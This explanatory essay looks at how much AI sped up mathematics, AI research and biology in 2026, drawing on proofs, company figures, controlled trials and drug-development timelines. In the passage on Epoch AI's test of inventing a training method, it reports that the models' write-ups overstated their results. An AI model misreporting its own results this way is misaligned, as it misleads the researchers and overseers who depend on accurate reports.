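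By 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster had a proof of blowup in Navier–Stokes without any outside force, again with heavy use of AI. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) says the proof follows one of the routes experts had expected to work. It first computes an approximate flow that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then shows that a true solution lies close to it.

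A human also guided the work behind a Google DeepMind result of 2 December. According to a Radar Digital report that month, the mathematician Carlo Pagano directed a team of AI agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from the 1980s.

AI contributed more of the strategy for proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles made of many rules, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says that even if some solution satisfies nearly all the rules, finding one that satisfies more than a tiny fraction can be as hard as the hardest problems in a class called NP. It follows that for many practical optimisation problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.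 OpenAI released an AI proof on 6 October. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One concerns linear programming, which covers tasks such as finding the cheapest diet that meets a list of nutritional requirements. Mathematicians had known an efficient method since 1979, but its number of steps grew with the number of digits in the data, which OpenAI's method avoids. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a weaker form of a conjecture from 1957. The polynomial version held that you can always get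 from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another by a fairly short path along its edges. The simplex method, the classic approach to linear programming, moves along such edges, so the disproof means that no version of it can always be fast.

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, on the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for more than 70 years whether every operation of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, as spinning a globe keeps its axis on the same line. The paper constructs an operation of this kind that keeps no such part within itself. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that an internal model found the argument and that Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it.

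### How much faster?

The Riemann hypothesis was open for 167 years, and the recorded work on the proof took six weeks. The ratio of the two, about 1,450, is a very poor measure of the speed-up because nobody worked on the problem full-time for 167 years. The proof also draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which an equally fast thinker in 1900 would have had to invent first.

A fairer comparison is with Andrew Wiles, who spent about eight years proving Fermat's Last Theorem, including a year repairing a gap. Alpöge's six weeks is about 70 times faster. If his earlier months with Claude count too, and the whole effort took half a year, the ratio falls to 16. This comparison covers only successful attempts, and many other mathematicians have spent years on famous problems without solving them.

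It's hard to say how long AI worked on most of the other problems. In October OpenAI released about 370 results, and Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that most of them came from a single prompt, which suggests that the AI worked very fast on each one. But the list of results doesn't show how many problems OpenAI tried, and a system that solved 370 out of 500 would be far better than one that solved 370 out of 50,000. Some of the results may also be wrong. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, says that OpenAI's papers contain errors serious enough to require retraction.

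Faster mathematics can also be expensive. The $15 million that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes would pay one mathematician for 100 years at $150,000 a year. The company may have sped up the work by years without making it cheaper, although AI keeps getting cheaper to run.

We also can't predict the pace in 2030 from the pace in late 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute listed seven prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved one in the next 25 years. AI helped settle two in under eleven weeks. At that rate, any list of seven would run out within months. AI is working through a stock of questions that people built up over generations. Once that stock runs out, the pace will depend on how quickly people or machines can find new questions worth answering.

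Even after these adjustments, AI probably already settles some kinds of well-posed problems more than ten times as fast as people did. The evidence for a speedup that large is much weaker for mathematics as a whole, because mathematicians do more than settle problems.

### Do theorems without understanding count as progress?

David Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." One of Bessis's own best theorems was easy to state and took only a few pages to prove. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. Other mathematicians later used those definitions, and a 700-page book grew partly out of them. But the profession gives its highest honours for proving hard theorems, so he fears that AI could wreck mathematics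 as a career while barely affecting what makes it valuable.

Two months before the unforced proof, Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the Navier–Stokes question matters little for practical purposes, since engineers and weather forecasters already know well what their simulations can do. He saw its main value as a source of new methods. He feared that a largely AI-generated solution might settle the question but make it less useful for further advances, because people would have less reason to look for the ideas that a human solution would have forced them to develop.

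Huiberts argues that whoever proves a theorem has a duty to explain which steps are new and to credit earlier work. By her count, OpenAI spread 372 results over 719 documents without proper attribution. A human mathematician who did this would have trouble getting the work published.

These are good reasons to want more than a computer's confirmation that a proof is correct, but that confirmation is still useful. Many papers prove results on the assumption that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalised form is true. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that he could guarantee only on that assumption. The guarantee became unconditional on 20 November, although hardly anyone understood why. Researchers can build on a theorem they can't explain, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

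Readable accounts have also begun to appear. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof, written with three AI systems, the day after the announcement, and a 265-page version a day later. The longer version still assumes thirteen steps without proof. Sernau's team released a longer edition of their rewrite, with about 300,000 lines and notes for human readers. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof at Cambridge, the audience nearly overfilled the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

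Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day in November by how well people had digested them. The proof of blowup in the Euler equations without an outside force was ready for people to read. The Navier–Stokes proof had a clear strategy but still needed to be written up properly, and the Riemann proof existed only as code. All three were new, so the difference came mostly from how much work people had put into explaining them. The five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem is further evidence that AI proofs can be readable.

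The first version of the Riemann proof looks like what Neil Lawrence worried about, the work of a machine with so much capacity that it has little need for short explanations. Yet when people asked for something shorter, Claude helped make the code about 230 times smaller within days. Shortening code doesn't necessarily produce good concepts, though, and nobody has yet shown that AI can regularly produce definitions as useful as the ones Bessis is proudest of.

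Human understanding could therefore become the bottleneck. Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years, even though checking it took a day. He also doubts that anyone will ever again need him to prove a theorem. These views are compatible because there may be more proofs to explain than ever, even if people are needed to find fewer of them.

Other mathematicians see this as good news. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Nestor Guillen (2026) thinks mathematicians should take pride in new ideas from language models, because the models draw on what generations of mathematicians wrote. He notes that the Navier–Stokes work relied on earlier work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Jeremy Avigad (2026) finds in *The Future of Mathematics* that the mood among his colleagues is generally positive, though they all expect their daily work to change.

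Human understanding of new mathematics may matter less to the pace of technology than it does to mathematicians. If AI systems do the next round of research, they can use a theorem that no person understands. They would still benefit from better concepts, because a good definition shortens later proofs for machines as well as people.

### Deutsch's fast mathematician

The results of 2026 suggest that Deutsch was right to single out pure mathematics as a subject that faster thinking would speed up. But he was talking about people, and none of these systems needed to be a person in his sense. Claude, for example, pursued a goal that Alpöge gave it. Mathematics has sped up without what Deutsch calls an AGI, which fits his view that tools can sometimes bring enormous gains.

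His expectation that machines would handle the "perspiration" and leave creative thinking to minds has held up less well. A completely new construction that had escaped experts for 24 years and the idea of chaining √x theta lifts are both hard to describe as perspiration. Deutsch could reply that a proof checker lets machines find such things by trying enormous numbers of variations, as evolution does. That would explain the success without crediting the machines with human creativity, but it would also mean that a field with a good enough checker can advance very fast without that creativity.

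He could also point out that people posed every one of these problems. In 1859 Riemann saw that the zeros of one function determine how the primes are distributed, and he could not have learned from a proof checker that this was worth asking about.

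## AI research, where each test costs computing power

A computer can check a proof in minutes, but an AI researcher with a new idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Unlike biologists, AI researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but the computing can be expensive. An H100, a chip that many AI companies use, rents for about $2.50 an hour. At that price, a 40-hour experiment on one chip costs $100, and a three-month training run on 10,000 chips would cost about $54 million.

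### From idea to result

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would reason better if its training text contained fewer near-duplicate pages. She first has to decide whether the idea is worth the computing power needed to test it. Then she writes code to remove the duplicates, trains one small model on the original text and another on the reduced text, and compares their scores. If the second model scores higher, she has to judge whether removing the duplicates caused the difference, because even two runs of the same code can score differently. Finally, she decides whether to pay for a test on a larger model, since a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

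AI agents, models that can run programs and work through many steps on their own, now do much of the middle of this process. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts its researchers' use of agents into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Use grew in all six between January and August 2026, notably for technical help and monitoring training runs, though high-level planning was still a tiny share of use. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal help channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for stuck colleagues.

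Agents still need supervision. A researcher had to step in at least once during more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues mention that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

AI can already be far better than people when someone else sets the goal and the scoring rule. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test in which Claude must speed up the training code for a small model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

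Claude is less impressive at choosing what to do. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, that copy preferred the models' suggestions about 20 per cent of the time. So Claude might give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but letting it make every decision would be risky.

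Another test measures how well a model chooses between whole projects. For each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, the model has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher would agree with the test's answers 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and random guessing would agree 50 per cent of the time. *Technical primer*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026, still describes people as setting priorities and judging which results to pursue.

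### What the companies' figures count

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several striking figures about how much of their work AI does.

| Measure | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude at Anthropic | over 90% in September 2026 | Claude's share of code contributions, important or not |
| Code contributed per Anthropic engineer | over 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter of 2026 | The amount of code |
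| AI research and development led by Claude at Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 | Work Claude did with only high-level human supervision, as rated by Anthropic's own models |
| Agents' working time at OpenAI | 3.1 agent workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | Running time, whether or not the agent succeeded |

The first two figures come from a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026. The third comes from a post Anthropic published in September. Chan and colleagues note that the share had been 1 per cent in March.

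None of these figures measures how much faster AI is improving. Suppose a researcher used to spend 30 per cent of her time writing code, and AI now makes that part 45 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, she gets through her work only about 1.4 times as fast.

Even that may be too generous, because writing 45 times as much code isn't the same as writing the same code 45 times as fast. When the figure was eight times, Anthropic said it almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Some of the extra code does jobs that people used to skip. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic would hardly have assigned anyone to it for four years, so the fixes made some of its software more reliable without saving it four years of work. The extra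 code also has to go through review, and Anthropic found that human reviewers had become a new bottleneck.

The 26 per cent figure is closer to what we want to know, but it is also hard to interpret. If Claude took over 26 per cent of a fixed amount of work and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. But the amount of work isn't fixed. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog points out that having AI changes which work a company does. If Claude mostly does things nobody would otherwise have bothered with, progress hardly changes. If it frees the best researchers to think about which experiments to run, the gain could be larger than 1.35.

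OpenAI similarly expects overall progress to speed up less than its own figures imply, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time.

### Trials of programmers' speed

A more direct way to measure AI's effect is to give people similar tasks with and without it. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

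The tools in that trial are long out of date, so we can learn little from it about how much AI helps programmers now. It is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

METR then ran a second trial with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers who had also been in the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. So the trial was missing many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, and this problem gets worse as AI gets better.

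The alternative is to ask researchers how much more they produce with AI. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites METR's finding about overestimates. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey of this kind for its small sample and the way it framed its questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk.

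### Can AI do the research itself?

Three experiments from the second half of 2026 tested AI as a researcher rather than as an assistant. Their results look contradictory at first.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) report the most favourable result in *TasteVal*, which tests how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results when given a problem. They wrote eight new tasks, on topics such as choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. To separate judgement from coding skill, they had the model describe each experiment in words. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code, ran it on one H100 and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time.

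Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The experts used the same coding agent but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two attempted each task, and only the best attempt counted. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as these best attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, a difference due mostly to the experts' pay.

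This kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two rates may differ because experts make most of their gains early and spend many hours on the last small improvements, so a model that is only slightly better can match an expert's final score in a fraction of the time.

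The models also invented very little. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 compare 540 of the models' final submissions, and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, with the published literature. It found no major new component in any of them. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of the experts' submissions, 72 per cent combined existing methods, 20 per cent adjusted a standard recipe, and 8 per cent changed the structure of a known method in some way.

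In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, directly tested whether AI models could invent a training method. They took a recent method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find a method that worked as well. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. The models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but still fell short, and they had already seen the method, so their results are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

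This is a harsh comparison, since Owen and Bye chose a method that people had published because it worked, and most researchers who set out to invent a training method would probably fail too. It also covers only one method. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that today's models can replace the people who invent such methods.

The third experiment gave agents even more freedom. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. The team gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and extra money for chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then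 reviewed what the agents wrote.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken chip set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed 11 collaborators beforehand, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas were good and resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But the agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments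 with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same problems.

The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But the agents' reviewing tool never accepted the papers either, and raised many of the same objections.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference is that newer models are better. In TasteVal, Opus 4.8, which Kirgis and colleagues used, was 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, compared with 2.3 times for Opus 5.5. AI might do better in the other two experiments if they were repeated with the newest models.

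The larger difference is in what the agents had to do. In TasteVal, someone had already turned the question into a score, and scoring usually took less than ten minutes. An agent could try something, see whether the score went up, and try again. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, agents had to decide what would count as an answer, how much evidence was enough, and when to give up on an idea. Owen and Bye's agents had a measurable target, but small adjustments did not get them much closer to it.

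TasteVal gives some support to this explanation. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop could be chance with so few tasks, and the experts had been able to see the rule. But the transcripts also show a weakness like the one Kirgis and colleagues found. The best experts measured how much scores varied by luck and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

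How much this weakness matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that great ideas such as the transformer come years apart. In between, it says, researchers mostly make a system bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude does this work very well. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology by members of Kirgis's team, expects quick gains wherever success is easy to measure, such as in making models cheaper to run, but doubts that these would lead to explosive progress. Its authors acknowledge that they are known for this position, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite view.

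Models that need less computing power matter more than this disagreement might suggest. The feedback-loop model of an intelligence explosion depends on software efficiency, which is among the easiest things to measure in AI research. Agents could contribute a lot to such a loop without ever having a great idea, if they kept finding ways to run the same model on fewer chips.

### How much faster is AI progress now?

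The best direct estimate comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company says AI makes its research significantly faster, but does not believe the work is going twice as fast. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic is less confident than before that the speedup is below twofold, the threshold in its safety policy.

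Anthropic's risk report covers events up to mid-July. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes a test in which models diagnose problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. The company's best internal model got 62.8 per cent right. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent.

Outsiders can look for a speed-up in models' benchmark results, many of which Epoch AI combines into a single index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year. This acceleration is the clearest in the record, and it came from a new kind of model rather than from automation. Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's code in 2024, so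 people must have done nearly all the work behind it.

The index has followed a straight line since then, which suggests that AI has not yet made progress dramatically faster. AI could still have had a smaller effect, because each point on the index may take more research than the last, and progress might have slowed without AI.

Anthropic's version of the index showed a jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that the apparent speed-up is 1.86-fold if the new trend starts with one earlier model and 4.28-fold if it starts with the next. An estimate that depends so much on the starting point isn't very reliable. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic does not think AI caused the jump, and its best internal model in July was only 1.5 points further ahead, or about a month of progress.

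A rough calculation suggests that making every researcher four times as productive would less than double the pace of progress. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the gains from research, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, progress would speed up only by a factor of about 1.6, the cube root of four. Doubling the pace would require researchers to be eight times as productive, and increasing it tenfold would require them to be a thousand times as productive.

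There is some evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026, new security rules forced OpenAI to cut the chips it used for one kind of training on its Astra models by 59 per cent in a week. Work on other models soon took up about 85 per cent of the freed chips, so OpenAI's researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting.

If chips are the bottleneck, choosing experiments well matters more than writing code quickly. On the same assumptions, a company that got 2.3 times as much out of its chips would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Its researchers would have to be about five times as productive to get that gain from faster work alone. Nobody knows whether the TasteVal result would hold at the leading companies, because its experiments ran one at a time on a single chip, while those companies run many at once on a far larger scale.

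AI may also make some experiments unnecessary by predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' errors were about halfway between those of a naive guess and the smallest error possible given the randomness in training. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90 per cent of that gap by about October 2030.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put TasteVal's three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI progress. This moved the model's median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it depends on AI's judgement improving as quickly in the leading companies' research as it has on TasteVal's eight tasks.

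## Biology and medicine, where tests need living things and time

An AI company can run more experiments by buying more chips, but a biologist has to wait for cells to divide and for patients to get better or worse. As Zitnik points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), each test in biomedical research is slow and expensive, and the result often answers only part of the question.

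### From an idea to a medicine

Most new drugs begin with a target, usually a protein that researchers think helps cause a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that changes what the target does, then adjust it until it is potent, reaches the right part of the body and does little harm. Researchers test it in cells and animals, and if they find nothing alarming, a regulator lets them test it in people.

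Trials in people have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. A regulator then reviews the results and decides whether doctors may prescribe the drug.

In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage takes and how many projects get through it:

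| Stage | Typical time | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 years | 34% |
| Phase 3 | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Approval and launch | 1.5 years | 91% |
| Whole process | 13.5 years | 4% |

At these rates, a company needs about 24 projects to produce one new medicine. A later analysis by BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade group, found even slower trials. From 2011 to 2020, drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from the start of Phase 1 to approval. Only 8 per cent of the drugs that entered Phase 1 were approved, compared with 12 per cent in Paul's figures.

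If AI could find a good drug molecule in an afternoon, the remaining steps would still take nine years, so by Amdahl's law the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast. Skipping animal tests too would raise this to 1.7 times. A tenfold speed-up would require getting from idea to approval in 16 months, but Phase 3 trials alone usually take longer.

### Rentosertib

We can compare this calculation with the history of a real drug, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue slowly fills the lungs. Many patients die within five years of diagnosis, and older drugs slow the scarring without stopping it. According to Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, rentosertib was the first drug to show promise in a Phase 2 trial after AI had both identified its target and designed it.

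Insilico used one AI system to find a target and another to design the drug, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*. PandaOmics ranked possible targets using the published literature and data on gene activity in diseased tissue. Insilico picked TNIK, an enzyme that passes signals inside cells and that nobody had tried to block in this disease. Chemistry42 then generated molecules that might block TNIK, and chemists made and tested the most promising ones.

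The project started in 2019, and Insilico had its molecule about 18 months later. In Paul's figures, this work takes 4.5 years, not including choosing the target. So AI seems to have made a third of the process about three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole process would then be about 1.3 times as fast, taking 10.5 years instead of 13.5.

The real dates are close to that. Insilico began its Phase 2 trial in China in April 2023 and gave the first Phase 3 patient a dose on 9 September 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, which would be 2029 or 2030, ten or eleven years after the project began. Even this schedule leaves out Phase 2b, the larger trial that many companies run before Phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*.

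The drug may still fail. According to GeneOnline, the Phase 2 trial had 71 patients, divided between three doses and a placebo. It mainly tested safety, but doctors also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. AJMC reports that after 12 weeks that volume had risen by an average of 98 ml in patients who took the highest daily dose all at once (95 per cent confidence interval 11 to 186), and had fallen by 20 ml in the placebo group (95 per cent confidence interval −116 to 76). Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common side effects that made patients stop treatment.

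A rough calculation from those intervals gives a difference between the groups of 119 ml, with a range from slightly below zero to about 250 ml. The benefit could therefore be large, or the result could be luck, especially as it was the best of three doses. Another drug for the same disease, ziritaxestat, also looked good in a small 12-week trial, but its maker, Galapagos, stopped both Phase 3 trials in 2021 because the benefits no longer justified the risks. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial should be much more informative because about 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for a year, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*.

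The wider record suggests that AI designs good molecules but may not yet choose better targets. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga and colleagues counted results up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase 1, 21 had succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, where a drug fails if its target doesn't matter to the disease, 4 out of 10 had succeeded, which is about normal. Ten drugs are too few to settle whether AI chooses better targets.

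### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold showed the same pattern earlier, with an enormous gain at one step and a much smaller one overall. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find this shape by experiment, researchers might grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it, which could take months or years. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 began predicting shapes from the amino-acid sequence alone, often about as accurately as an experiment. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters had worked out roughly 200,000 structures in half a century.

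Half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to the developers of AlphaFold, as Scientific American notes. But *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) classes protein structure as an "easy" problem. Solving it took a lot of engineering, but researchers knew from the beginning what to optimise. AlphaFold also learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Few other problems in biology have such a clear goal and so much good data.

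AlphaFold hasn't replaced experiments. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies research policy, found in 2025 that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Productive laboratories may simply have adopted it sooner, but there is also reason to expect a direct gain, because a predicted shape helps researchers interpret blurry data. They still need the data because the predictions can be wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental results and found substantial errors in about a tenth of the parts predicted with the highest confidence.

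Predicted protein shapes can be good enough to start a search for a drug. Lyu and colleagues, in *AlphaFold2 structures guide prospective ligand discovery* (2024), used a computer to screen vast libraries of molecules against both predicted and measured shapes of two proteins. About the same share of the chosen molecules worked in the laboratory whichever kind of shape was used. But even if a predicted shape saved a full year of the 13.5 years it takes to develop a drug, the drug would arrive only 1.08 times as fast.

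This arithmetic leaves out research that nobody would have tried without AlphaFold. Biologists usually look for new enzymes by searching for genes similar to known ones, which misses enzymes that have kept their shape while their sequence changed. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, the gene-editing pioneer Jennifer Doudna and her colleagues searched by predicted shape instead and found previously unknown relatives of Cas13, an enzyme that cuts RNA.

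Protein design has since sped up unevenly too. Scientists once needed months to design a binder, a protein that sticks to a chosen target. AI has cut the design time to days or weeks, but Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. If design falls from twelve weeks to almost nothing and testing still takes three weeks, the whole process becomes five times as fast. Laboratory biology could speed up much more than medicine because its tests are shorter.

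### What 950 agents found in viral DNA

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR, which bacteria use to fight viruses, became the basis of modern gene editing.

The scientists asked Claude to find new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that about 950 agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human help. For each task, one agent planned and did the work, and another reviewed it. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

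During a side investigation, an agent was reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, and noticed a repeating pattern. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report. The system it found, which Anthropic named ART, consists of the enzyme, a neighbouring gene and between 3 and 21 copies of a stretch of DNA about 200 letters long.

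Anthropic's human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In other researchers' published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. So the repeats are real and active and probably do something for the virus, but nobody knows what. The team has not shown that the enzyme works, let alone that anyone could use it to edit genes.

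Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes that Claude was first. He says he came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team had known about the repeats for more than a year but hadn't published. The team had shared unpublished work with Claude, and Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained its models on it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the company replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not see them. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre told CNN he can't show that Anthropic took his work.

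Others object that people did more than the announcement suggests. Anthropic's technical report says that after the search, "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code." Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and said AI systems like Claude are very good at grunt work when experts direct them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was more careful than the announcement and wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

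A third complaint is about the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) describes a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports this. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, which is the stage ART has reached. In 2007, experiments showed that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. Scientists turned it into an editing tool in 2012, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in 2023.

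Who deserves the credit matters less for the pace of science. If the agents worked independently of Mestre, it is impressive that they found in a day something a specialist team had considered worth years of study, and that they chose where to look without being told. But AI that did the 1987 step in a day would have saved little of the 36 years CRISPR took to reach patients, unless it also sped up the later steps.

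### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects this to start once AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can do a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods and directing experiments.

His argument relies on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more you achieve by adding intelligence alone. He borrows the idea from economists, who apply it to labour and equipment. An air force short of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, he says, the benefits of more intelligence can be limited by the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and the laws of physics. He expects that, over time, intelligence will provide ways around many of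 these limits, such as new, faster experiments.

He thinks the returns in biology are high because a few breakthroughs, such as CRISPR and cheap genome sequencing, drive most of its progress. The same scientists often make several of these breakthroughs, which suggests that skill matters. Many could also have come earlier, and his example is CRISPR, which scientists knew about for 25 years before anyone used it to edit genes.

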